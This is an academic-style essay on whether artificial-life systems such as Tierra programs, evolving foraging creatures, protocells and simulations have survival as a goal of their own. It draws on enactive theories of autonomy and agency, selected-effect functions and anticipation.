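In a typical genetic algorithm, the simulator scores each candidate solution to a problem using a formula called a fitness function and copies the best ones. Tierra has no such formula. A creature leaves descendants if it copies itself before the reaper reaches it, and the traits that help it do this depend partly on the other creatures. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes a later model that also has no separate process for evaluating or selecting creatures.

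Ray could change what selection rewarded in Tierra without altering any creature. One setting determined how much processor time a creature received for its size, and could favour small creatures, large ones or neither. In one run that favoured large creatures, their programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions. The ancestor had the same 80 instructions whichever setting Ray chose, so a change in what selection rewards need not change anything the creature pursues. Ray wrote that Tierran creatures "invent their own fitness functions", but a fitness function in this sense only describes which variants leave more copies, so the phrase does not show that the creatures set themselves a standard.

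Copying itself is also a poor way for the ancestor to stay alive, even though selection rewards it. The reaper starts only when the soup is nearly full, so it would never kill a lone ancestor that didn't copy itself. A random mutation would eventually damage that ancestor, but at the background rate Ray gave, one would hit it only about once in 7.5 million steps. An ancestor that does copy itself fills the soup in about 400,000 steps. The reaper then starts, and the ancestor, as the oldest creature, is likely to be near the front of the queue.

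### Parasites and their enemies

A single flipped bit can turn one of the ancestor's internal patterns into the pattern that marks its end. A creature born with this mutation calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only that many. Its offspring lack the copying procedure and can't reproduce alone. But creatures find that procedure by searching for a pattern, and the search leads to a complete creature if one is close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions. The offspring then run their neighbour's code to copy themselves, which makes them parasites.

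Parasites do well when the system favours small creatures, but they depend on their hosts. If hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, and each failure brings them closer to the front of the reaper's queue. As the parasites die off, the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles. Other ways of reproducing evolved in response to the parasites:

| Creature | Instructions | How it reproduces |
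|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Uses a host, and can coexist with the resistant type |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copies itself only when it is next to similar creatures |
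| Cheater | 27 | Intercepts control as it passes between social hyper-parasites |

After a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the hyper-parasite's code doesn't return control. It loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

These programs are much less purposeful than they may seem to an observer, who might naturally describe them as competitors using clever strategies. The first parasite came from a creature that had miscalculated its own length. The creature copied whatever lay between two patterns, which was little more than half of its code, and nothing in its program detected the mistake. Likewise, when a hyper-parasite takes control of a parasite's processor, the parasite keeps copying without checking which creature it is copying.

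### Whether a Tierran program is an agent

Ray's analysis makes Franklin and Graesser's definition fairly easy to apply. He treated a Tierran program's search for patterns as a kind of measurement, and its copying of instructions and claiming of memory as effects on its world. The program also keeps acting until it dies.

The parasite fits the definition better than the ancestor. The patterns the ancestor searches for lie inside its own code, so it normally finds only itself. The parasite's searches succeed or fail depending on which creatures are nearby. Its actions can also affect what it finds later, because parasites that crowd out their hosts leave fewer copying procedures within reach.

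Franklin and Graesser listed computer viruses among software agents, so they would probably have accepted a program whose agenda was to copy itself, or more exactly, to copy whatever lies between two patterns. Survival is a much weaker candidate for that agenda, because the ancestor's routine never checks its place in the queue or changes what it does when death is near. Scrambling a parasite's searches would shorten its life, but only because those searches are a step in copying and the reaper penalises failure.

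### An inherited standard of good and bad

A Tierran program contains nothing that rates one situation above another. Ackley and Littman's creature inherits an evaluation network that rates situations, and those ratings guide its learning.

A creature's senses give it a lot of information, but no direct measure of how well it is doing. According to *Learning and evolution*, a review that cites Ackley and Littman, evolution may be able to turn this information into "self-generated reinforcement signals". Suppose some creatures inherit a score that rises near plants, and others inherit one that rises near carnivores. The first group learns to find food, and the second learns to walk into danger. Over generations, the first kind of score becomes common. Survival determines which scores spread, but no creature needs a score for being alive. It pursues the situations that its own network rates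 highly.

Even Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo blur this distinction when they write that each agent "internally optimizes for maximum expected survival". A creature would learn in exactly the same way whether its score favored survival or worked against it.

### What learning and evolution each contributed

Ackley and Littman compared creatures that could learn, evolve or do both. They found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials, which stopped at 2,000 steps, included populations of each kind:

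| Type of creature | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 9% |
| Fixed networks, neither learning nor evolving | 905 | 799 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2% |

Learning accounted for most of the improvement in survival. Adding evolution to it increased mean survival time by only about 61 steps, and creatures that evolved without learning did worse than those that moved at random. These results are therefore weak evidence that selection had produced a good evaluation network. In the learning-only trials, offspring inherited nothing from their parents, so selection could not have improved the network over the generations. Yet those populations lasted almost as long as the ones that could both learn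 and evolve.

The time limit in the 2026 trials may explain part of this. Ackley and Littman followed one population for more than three million steps, about 1,500 times as long. The newer figures measure how learning affects survival in the short run, but we can infer little from them about the kind of evaluation that selection eventually produces.

The long run produced what Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call the shielding effect. If creatures inherit action networks that already make them behave well, selection does little to correct an evaluation network that guides learning badly. For example, a creature might flee carnivores from birth even though its evaluation network would give it a higher score for being near one. It rarely gets close enough to learn to approach them, so it survives and passes on both networks. If the evaluation network defines a creature's innate goals, as Roupassov-Ruiz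 and Zuo say, this well-adapted creature has the goal of being near carnivores.

Selection rewards creatures that reproduce, even though reproducing leaves them with less energy to survive on. In the 2026 version, a creature needs at least 60 units of energy to reproduce and uses 50 in doing so, enough for about 167 moves. A fully fed creature that never reproduced could go longer without food, but its weights would disappear when it died.

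Learning can even work against reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied evolving agents that learn from rewards which actions to prefer. They pointed out that because mating was one of these actions, an agent might learn to stop mating. It would then be pursuing its rewards successfully but producing no more offspring.

### Drives in living things

Biologists use "fitness" to mean, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes. Animals can promote their fitness without aiming at it. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, usually find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This works on a dark beach, but street lights behind the beach can lead them inland, where many die. The hatchlings are responding to light, which used to be a reliable guide to safety.

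Human values have also become partly independent of what selection favours. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) argues that our values are independent of the process that favoured our species, so a species can succeed by one standard and fail by another. People who use contraception may want sex, companionship and time for other things, even though evolution shaped some of these desires through their effects on reproduction.

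Researchers disagree about how much of an animal's behaviour comes from learning during its life. Steven Byrnes, answering a forum question about evolution (CuriousApe11, 2023, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*), wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning system, including its reward function. He contrasted this view, which resembles Ackley and Littman's model, with that of researchers such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give learning a smaller role. On either view, an animal could act on its evolved drives without representing fitness.

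In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished between treating an organism as an agent pursuing a goal and treating natural selection as an agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among variants. He thought biologists could legitimately treat an organism as an agent, but only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal.

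An animal's eyes, legs and stomach serve a single goal if they all contribute to its survival and reproduction. Conflict between genes can prevent this. For instance, some genes get into more than the usual half of an animal's sperm but make the animal less fertile. What helps such a gene spread then differs from what helps the animal reproduce, so no single goal accounts for all the animal's traits.

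Okasha's condition helps identify the goal that an organism's traits serve, but it doesn't show that this goal guides the organism's behaviour. A turtle hatchling's traits may be perfectly unified around survival and reproduction even though light alone determines which way it crawls. A Tierran hyper-parasite's instructions are also fairly unified, but around making copies of itself. The imaginary creature with two networks is less unified, because one network makes it flee carnivores while the other scores them favourably.

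### A survival goal in all but name

One might object that this separation is too strict. A mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and operates a switch, yet we say the thermostat regulates the temperature, not the shape of the strip. Similarly, hunger may respond to signals from the stomach and blood, but it exists because it helped earlier animals stay alive. On this view, a drive that selection preserved because it protected the animals that had it is effectively a goal of survival, even if nothing in the animal represents survival.

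This view has the advantage of explaining why the hatchling that crawls to a street light has made a mistake. If its only goal were to reach the light, it would have succeeded, but the history of the drive provides a standard by which it failed.

However, the same history supports other goals. Hunger made animals eat, which gave them energy, kept them alive longer and so allowed them to have more offspring. Every link in this chain helps explain why hunger spread, so the history doesn't single out survival as the goal. When survival and reproduction conflict, selection often favours reproduction. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after swimming upriver to spawn. If evolutionary history determined the salmon's overall goal, that goal would have to be reproduction.

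A defender could reply that particular drives have narrower goals. Fear of predators, for instance, could plausibly have survival as its goal, since it helps an animal to reproduce mainly by keeping it alive. But that doesn't make survival the goal of the whole animal, whose other drives may put its life at risk.

It is also unclear why a drive's history should determine what a creature pursues now. Suppose two creatures in the grid world have identical networks. One inherited them after a thousand generations of selection, while the other got them by chance in the first generation. They would behave identically in every situation, yet on the historical view only the first would have survival as its goal. Franklin and Graesser's agenda is something a system acts in pursuit of, so a difference that never affects how the creature acts seems irrelevant to what its agenda is. Their definition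 therefore favours treating the evaluation network as the source of the creature's agenda, whatever the network's origin.

### Changing the world

Behaviour in a familiar environment can't show whether a creature pursues survival or only the drive, because the same actions satisfy the drive and keep the creature alive. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo kept the effects of food and danger the same throughout, so the survival times in their study can't show this either. To tell which the creature pursues, an experimenter would have to change the world so that following the drive no longer protected it.

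Two hypothetical creatures live in a world like theirs. The first creature's score rises whenever it eats a plant, while the second's rises and falls with its energy and health. In ordinary conditions, both learn to eat plants. Then the experimenter changes the plants so that each one provides no energy and removes 0.1 units of health. The first creature's score still rises when it eats, so it keeps eating until the tenth plant kills it, unless it starves first. The second creature's score falls whenever it eats a plant, so it learns to avoid them.

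The second creature's goal is closer to survival, but a subtler change could show that the two still differ. If a plant restored energy immediately and caused death 50 steps later without warning, the second creature would learn to eat it too. A creature that avoided these plants after seeing others eat them and die would be responding to something closer to survival.

Another test would offer protection that satisfies no existing drive. For example, pressing a lever might make a creature safe from carnivores for 100 steps without changing its energy or health. The second creature would get no immediate reward for pressing the lever, so it would be unlikely to learn to use it. A creature that aimed to survive, and had learned what the lever did, would press it when a carnivore approached.

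In all these tests, the creature needs a fair chance to discover the change. A creature that aimed to survive would still eat a deadly plant if it had no reason to think the plant was dangerous. The hatchlings are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because they may have no way to tell a street light from the bright horizon over the sea. An animal that could detect the danger, had time to learn from it and still followed the drive would be stronger evidence.

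## Decide whether a built-in goal can be the system's own

Even if a creature in the grid world passes all these tests, a programmer may have written the goal of survival into it. Franklin and Graesser's definition requires an agent to pursue its "own agenda".

On one view, a goal's origin doesn't matter as long as the goal moves the system to act. Franklin and Graesser counted even a system whose only drive is to obey George as an agent, and Covrigaru and Lindsay thought that whether a goal was built in was irrelevant to autonomy.

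The enactive view, which draws on a movement in theoretical biology that began in the 1970s, sets a higher standard, on which a goal is the system's own only if failing at it threatens the processes that make up the system. A bacterium that finds no sugar eventually falls apart, but a cleaning robot that leaves the floor dirty carries on as before, so the dirt matters only to the robot's owner. Someone who holds the first view can accept all this and still say that cleaning is the robot's own goal, because they use "own" to describe what controls the behaviour, not who or what is worse off if it fails.

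### Systems that produce themselves

The enactive view starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for the organisation of living things. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) take from this tradition the definition of an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which keep regenerating the network and mark the system off from its surroundings. A cell meets this definition because it makes its own enzymes and membrane, while a car factory does not because it makes cars rather than factories.

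Varela later extended the idea to systems that do not manufacture anything, as long as their processes depend on one another and form a recognisable unit. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, added that the unit must exist under precarious conditions, meaning that any one of its processes would tend to run down or stop if it were isolated from the rest under otherwise the same physical conditions. The stones of an arch hold one another up, but the arch is not precarious in this sense because a stone that falls out stays intact. An enzyme outside a cell also lasts for a while, but it eventually breaks down and nothing replaces it.

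In *Embodied cognition and circular causality*, Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) give two reasons why living things are in this position. They are delicate, as a rock may be, so stronger forces around them can easily damage them. Unlike a rock, they are also dissipative, so they come to rest unless they keep taking in energy or matter.

Survival thus becomes the first source of norms, the standards by which some states or actions count as better than others. A cell survives only if its reactions happen in certain ways, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone observes it. Jonas, the philosopher who argued that organisms own their identities, wrote that for metabolism, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

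### Why self-production is not enough

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone is too crude a standard, because a system either produces itself or does not. Froese and colleagues cite him on this point and quote Varela, who thought there could be no intermediate cases.

A bacterium with enough sugar for an hour and another with enough for a minute are both producing themselves now, so by this standard neither is worse off. Only the final collapse counts as a failure, and by then no bacterium is left to act. The standard therefore cannot explain why more sugar would be better for the second bacterium now, or why it should swim towards some.

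Di Paolo's solution was to require adaptivity as well. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limits of its viability, and it can respond before it reaches them. This allows for degrees of better and worse. It also gives an action a structure, which Di Paolo described in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote. The system senses that things are getting worse, starts a response, reverses the trend and then stops responding. A bacterium goes through these phases when it changes course as the sugar around it thins out, then swims straight on once the supply improves.

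Covrigaru and Lindsay proposed borderline states with a similar purpose, but a designer had to choose them. An adaptive system's responses have to depend on what its own processes need.

### Acting and being acted on

Barandiaran and colleagues built this idea into their definition of agency. They say an agent must have its own identity, be the source of its interaction with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that interaction according to a norm (normativity).

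They rejected two obvious ways to define the asymmetry. One is to say that a system acts when it supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still steers where it wants to go. The other is to look for a statistical pattern in which changes inside the system come before changes outside it. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls differ physically for only a fraction of a second, so an observer would need many nearly identical falls to detect the difference.

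Their own answer is that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with the world. If *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment and *Q* is the set of conditions on their interaction, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\subseteq Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third introduces an asymmetry because, for some period *T*, the system alters *p*, which is part of *Q*. For example, a diver on a cliff stands on solid ground at first. A few muscle movements change that condition, and gravity causes nearly all of the motion that follows.

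The researchers acknowledge that whoever models a system often has to choose what counts as a condition and what as an ordinary variable. Their third equation therefore doesn't always determine whether a system is acting.

Normativity requires that the system can fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but an animal can fail to find food. The norm must also come from the system itself, or at least the system must have made it its own, as people do with social norms. Barandiaran and colleagues tested the conditions on five cases:

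| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
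| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A goal can be a system's own even when the system is not the agent pursuing it. Staying warm is good for the kitten by its own standard, even when its mother is the one who acts to keep it warm. The same kitten is an agent when it crawls towards her, because "agent" here describes a system's part in a particular interaction.

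### The full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe the kind of organisation that would produce all three features. In slightly simplified form, their definition is that a system *S* is an agent in its interaction with an environment *E* if and only if:

1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*. This means that:
   - *S* is a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that each would run down in isolation;
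   - *E* consists of the outside processes that can affect *S* and that *S* affects;
   - *S* needs certain conditions, which its own organisation determines and which depend on *E*.
2. *S* modulates the interaction adaptively. This means that:
   - *S* alters the constraints on the interaction;
   - the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

The network of dependence determines what belongs to the system, and the network's needs determine the norms. The system is also the source of its actions, because it changes its interaction in ways that help meet those needs.

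This definition, read literally, might include a candle flame. Burning turns wax into vapour, the vapour fuels the burning, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Each of these processes would stop without the others. The draught also changes the flame's exchange with its surroundings in a way that keeps it alight. The second clause requires only that the change help maintain the system, which is weaker than Di Paolo's requirement that the system respond to a worsening trend.

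Vernon and colleagues take a distinction from the philosopher Mark Bickhard that would exclude the flame. A self-maintaining system contributes to the conditions it needs. A recursively self-maintaining system can also switch between ways of doing so as its circumstances change. A bacterium can change direction, but a flame that is running out of wax has no other way to keep burning. The enactive account needs this stronger requirement to separate agents from other self-maintaining systems.

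### A protocell with three reactions

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, keeps the three conditions but approaches them through physics and chemistry, starting with the different ways things persist. A tornado, unlike a rock, lasts only while energy flows through it, and it disappears when the weather changes because it cannot control the conditions it depends on. A network of chemical reactions can do more to maintain itself, since different molecules can contribute in different ways.

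His example is a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

$$A\rightarrow B+W,\qquad B\rightarrow C+M,\qquad C+F\rightarrow 2A$$

Here *F* is food, *W* is waste and *M* is a molecule that assembles with others of its kind into a membrane around the reactions. Added together, the three steps give

$$A+F\rightarrow 2A+W+M$$

One turn of the cycle therefore uses up a food molecule, turns one *A* into two and adds a molecule to the membrane. If the food runs out, the remaining *A* turns into *B* and then into *C*, where the process stops. The protocell then makes no more *M*, so it can't replace membrane molecules as they decay, and the membrane eventually fails.

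The reactions also determine what counts as going well. The protocell has to make *M* fast enough to keep up with the decay. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle running, but slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst. These limits follow from how the parts depend on one another, so nobody needs to choose them.

Barandiaran considers the protocell an agent when it regulates its exchange with its surroundings to meet these needs. The simplest candidate is a protocell whose membrane adjusts what passes in and out. A clearer case is a protocell that propels itself towards higher concentrations of food.

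Barandiaran uses an idea from the philosopher Denis Walsh to support the claim that such behaviour is goal-directed. Walsh's idea is that a goal-directed system should use different means to reach the same goal when its circumstances change. But a thermostat does this when it runs the heating for longer on a cold day, so the idea doesn't show whose goal the system is pursuing. The protocell differs from the thermostat because its goal comes from the organisation that the goal serves.

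### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy that can describe how the two systems differ. A system has behavioural autonomy to the extent that it acts without human help, achieves or sets goals, and copes with a changing environment. It has constitutive autonomy if its own processes produce and sustain it as a distinct thing. They found that artificial life researchers used "autonomy" for both, often without saying which they meant.

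They put Franklin's work on the behavioural side, citing a book in which he described humans and thermostats alike as having a single overriding concern, what to do next. They thought such talk was generally a loose metaphor. They also thought the behavioural approach was so inclusive that it might make the word meaningless, while the constitutive approach excluded nearly everything that artificial life researchers build. They proposed treating the two as separate dimensions and then investigating how they are connected in living things. Vernon and colleagues suggest that they are connected because an organism has to behave in ways that secure the external conditions its internal processes need.

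Ackley and Littman's foraging creature has more behavioural autonomy than a thermostat but no constitutive autonomy. Froese and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which a researcher takes an agent's existence for granted, specifies the limits it must stay within and models only its behaviour. They call such an agent constitutively autonomous "by definition only", and the foraging creature seems to be an example. The program removes the creature when its energy reaches zero, but no process in the creature breaks down for lack of energy.

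The enactive condition has to be that failure undermines the system through the system's own workings, not just that failure ends it. In the protocell, a lack of food stops the cycle because *C* can't turn back into *A* without *F*. Suppose instead that a designer fits a robot with a device that destroys it whenever it fails to bring coffee. Failure now threatens the robot, but its parts still don't need coffee, and the designer could attach the same device to any other task. The grid world's rule about energy, under which a creature that fails to eat ceases to exist, is closer to this device.

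### Whether an algorithm can have goals of its own

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna argues for the much broader conclusion that no algorithm can be an agent in the sense that organisms are.

Jaeger starts from the claim that an organism's primary goal is to continue existing. The organism has this goal because it manufactures itself, not because anyone gave it the goal. Its processes limit and direct one another, and each of these constraints depends on others and helps produce others. An algorithm, however, gets its instructions, objective, data and computer from people, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on somebody's behalf.

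He applies this to large language models. They learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, which can make it hard to see that anyone gave them a goal, but he thinks their developers still set them the task of completing phrases. He doesn't expect larger models to differ, because he thinks agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

Jaeger adds that engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy those genes. Its proteins fold into their working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

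The argument that an algorithm's goals come "from outside" can mean two things. If it means that somebody else originally supplied the goal, it rules out too much. Chemists may one day assemble a working cell from its ingredients, and it would be strange to deny that the cell needed food for its own sake just because chemists made it. Jaeger himself predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory, so he evidently thinks people could make something with goals of its own.

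Whether a goal is the system's own is better judged by how the system works now than by how it originated. The assembled cell would keep rebuilding the parts that make it need food, while an ordinary program does nothing to produce the computer it runs on. This difference is a good reason to deny that present algorithms have goals in the enactive sense, but it doesn't show that they lack goals in Franklin and Graesser's sense, which doesn't require self-production.

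Di Paolo and Iizuka were more hopeful about artificial systems. They agreed that if a designer fully specifies a system, its goals are extrinsic to it. But they thought a designer could instead set up conditions in which a system would form and sustain itself. Adding a component that assigns goals would not be enough. They used a model of an agent that issues instructions to itself to show how fragile autonomy is when researchers treat it as one more function to build in.

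### Human aims in artificial organisms

In *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'* (2020), Elena Popa reached a similar conclusion about artificial organisms from a different theory, the selected-effect theory of functions. According to this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that caused selection to favour it. If a butterfly's colours helped its ancestors avoid predators, that is what the colours are for, even if nobody intended it.

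Popa argues that artificial organisms differ from living ones in kind, not just in their degree of behavioural autonomy. If the difference were only one of degree, the same kinds of explanation should be available for both. Evolutionary history can explain the purposes of a living thing's behaviour, but Popa thinks artificial organisms have no such history, so we have to explain theirs by what their makers wanted. An observer who finds autonomy in such an organism may be seeing a "mere projection of human agency".

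The examples support this fairly well. In a program by Karl Sims, a person chose the most attractive images, and the program bred new ones from them. Researchers made xenobots, tiny living machines, by arranging cells from frog embryos into shapes that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. The algorithm looked for shapes that would perform tasks the researchers had chosen, such as moving around or transporting objects.

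The argument is less convincing for systems such as Tierra, whose programs have a long history of inheritance and differential survival. Popa argues that even when selection is automatic, its criterion is part of the programmer's design, so the process at most simulates natural selection. This reasonably describes a program that scores its creatures against a target, but it is harder to apply to Tierra, which has no such target.

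Farmers have bred cows to produce more milk than their calves need. Popa says that such traits in domesticated animals have biological functions that people have modified or taken over for their own purposes. But a cow's hunger is still her own, even if a farmer carefully planned her breeding. Human aims can therefore explain why a creature exists without making all its goals human ones.

The enactive view can explain the cow, because she will die if she doesn't eat. It differs most clearly from Popa's theory in the case of a protocell that forms by chance. According to the selected-effect theory, the protocell's parts would have no functions, because they have no history of selection. On the enactive view, food would already be good for the protocell.

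### Drives that nobody chose

People did not choose their basic drives either. Hunger and fear evolved, and people learned many of their other aims from parents and teachers. If a goal that came from elsewhere can't be a system's own, then hardly any human goal is a person's own.

This objection works against arguments that rely on a goal's origin. It is much weaker against the enactive view, which doesn't require anyone to have chosen a goal. Hunger is a person's own because starvation breaks down the body that hunger helps to maintain.

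That reply works for hunger but less easily for other aims. A mathematician will not die if she fails to prove a theorem, yet proving it seems to be as much her own goal as eating lunch. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they do not restrict agency to living things or biological needs. They suggest that habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices could also form self-sustaining networks. The mathematician's work might belong to a set of habits that sustain one another and would weaken if she never made progress.

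This extension makes it harder to deny that robots can have norms, because habits do not build the body that carries them out. If a network of habits can have norms even though metabolism maintains its body, then a network of activities in a robot might have norms even though engineers maintain its hardware. The enactive view can exclude such robots more easily if it requires metabolism, but it then has difficulty accounting for much of human life.

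In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, acts as an external constraint on the agent. The fixed evaluation network in Ackley and Littman's creature looks like such a constraint. But animals have fixed reflexes too, such as blinking when something touches the eye. The researchers list reflexes among the questions they have not settled, so the footnote is not yet a firm reason to treat the creature's drives differently from an animal's.

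### Four systems compared

The three conditions give different results for a thermostat, a robot that drives to a charger when its battery is low, a protocell that swims towards food, and a computer simulation of that protocell:

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. Its parts last whether or not it is working, and people decide what belongs to it. | Arguable. It switches the heating, but a modeller could treat the switch as an ordinary variable. | No. A person chooses the temperature, and a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat. |
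| Self-recharging robot | In part. Its activity keeps itself going, but it doesn't rebuild its body. | Yes. It changes its own position and connects itself to the charger. | Disputed. A flat battery stops its activity, but a designer chose when it should recharge. |
| Protocell | Yes. Its reactions renew one another and the membrane. | Yes. It changes its movement and so its access to food. | Yes. Without food, the cycle stops and the membrane fails. |
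| Simulated protocell | Yes within the simulation, if the simulated reactions form the cell without a rule that defines it as a unit. | Yes within the simulation, if those reactions also control its movement. | Disputed. Lack of food ends the simulated cycle but doesn't threaten anything in the computer. |

Electric current drives the robot's motors, the motors take the robot to the charger, and the charger restores the current. Each process depends on another and would soon stop without it, so the robot's activity appears to satisfy the first part of the 2009 definition, but its body doesn't. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again when somebody charges it, while a starved cell decays.

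Barandiaran excludes robots because they need people to design and maintain them. The need for maintenance is not decisive, since a tapeworm also depends on another organism to survive. A better reason is that robots make none of their own parts, whereas a tapeworm makes its tissues from what it takes in. A robot that used its energy to replace worn components would be closer to the protocell, even if people had built the first version.

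### Whether a simulated cell is precarious

A program could simulate the protocell by tracking molecules of *A*, *B*, *C*, *F*, *M* and *W* on a grid and applying the three reactions and a rule for how membrane molecules decay. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simulation of a self-producing system in 1974. Froese and colleagues report that researchers still disagreed about whether such a simulated system could be autopoietic or could only model an autopoietic system.

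A group in San Sebastián led by Alvaro Moreno has argued that simulations start from the wrong materials. The group's objection, as Froese and Di Paolo explain in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (2008), is that a simulation's building blocks are inert. Real molecules react because of their own structure, while a number in a computer's memory changes only because the program changes it. A programmer could make a simulated membrane last indefinitely by deleting the rule for decay, which is impossible with a real membrane.

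Jaeger accepts that algorithms can imitate the circular organisation of a cell. He mentions cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life) and programs that can rewrite their own rules. But he finds it extremely unlikely that such a simulation would capture everything essential about a living system. Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise warn against confusing a model with an instance of what it models. A model of a cell can help biologists understand precariousness without being precarious itself.

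A defender of the simulated cell can reply that the 2009 definition refers to processes that depend on one another and doesn't mention chemistry. Inside the simulation, the rule for decay applies to every membrane molecule, and the cell can't suspend it. The programmer's power to change the rule doesn't help the cell. Froese and Di Paolo also point out that the San Sebastián objection concerns metabolism, which may not be the only way for a system to sustain an identity.

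Froese and Di Paolo acknowledge a separate difficulty: the experimenter usually decides in advance what counts as an individual. In a program that evolves robot controllers, for instance, the experimenter has to specify where one robot ends and another begins. They suggest using the evolutionary method to find a medium in which an individual might form, instead of applying it to ready-made agents. They built a model along these lines but concluded that it did not meet all the requirements.

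Whether the simulated cell is precarious depends on what Di Paolo and Iizuka mean by "otherwise equal physical conditions". If they mean the conditions of the computer, the cell isn't precarious, since the processor can go on updating the grid after the cell has died. If they mean the conditions of the simulated world, the cell is precarious, since its reactions run down when isolated from one another. The word "physical" favours the first interpretation, but they also allow for autonomy at many levels of description, which favours the second.

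The foraging creature isn't precarious on either interpretation, because its energy doesn't hold its parts together even within the grid world. Survival could be its own goal in Franklin and Graesser's sense, but not in the enactive sense.

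## Decide whether survival alone is enough

A cell that keeps rebuilding its membrane has survival as its own goal, even by the enactive standard, but it may still not be an agent. If salty water damages the membrane, the cell may respond only by making more membrane until the leak closes. Skin closes over a cut in a similar way, and few people would call skin an agent.

### From self-maintenance to anticipation

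In *A Matter of Time*, a paper from June 2026, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson of Binghamton University argue that agency requires more than maintaining oneself. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | Order that the system doesn't maintain itself, as in a flame |
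| Goal-directedness | Steers towards states and processes that keep it viable | Pursuing a goal that somebody else assigned, or settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Adjusts its interaction with the environment using an anticipatory structure of its own | Fixed feedback control of variables that somebody else chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, what it can do and what counts as viable for it | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of possibilities |

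Here, a constraint is a fairly lasting structure that channels faster processes, as an enzyme channels chemical reactions. The four conditions are not stages that every system goes through in order. For example, a virus on its own can't rebuild the structures it needs, but it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host.

López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness roughly as the pursuit of survival by a system that maintains itself. They think such a system may still act mainly by restoring itself after a disturbance, whereas an agent acts in light of what has not happened yet. A cell that repairs its leaking membrane is goal-directed, but one that swam away when the water started to get saltier, before any damage, would be a better candidate for agency.

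They connect this with Bickhard's account of error. When a system selects one way of interacting with its surroundings over another, it presupposes that conditions are right for that interaction to keep the system going. The cell's escape presupposes that the water ahead is less salty. If it is saltier, the cell has made a mistake by its own standard.

One could object that anticipation only makes a system better at surviving. A creature that looks for food only once its energy is low may be too weak to reach it. On this view, agents are the same kind of system as other self-maintaining systems, but more competent.

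López-Díaz and Gershenson can reply that it also matters where the anticipation comes from. The battery limit also makes the Mars rover act before it is in trouble, but engineers chose both the variable and the limit. An agent in their sense must produce, maintain and be able to revise the structures that link its sensing to its acting.

### How to test for anticipation

To detect anticipation, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a pair of numbers. A researcher predicts how viable the system will be later, using only its surroundings and immediate reactions, and measures the error, *L*₀. The researcher then adds the internal states that might carry information about the future and measures the new error, *L*₁. The first number is the improvement:

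$$G_{\text{pred}}=L_0-L_1$$

The second number, *G*_int, measures how much worse the system gets at protecting its future when the researcher disrupts those internal states without otherwise weakening it.

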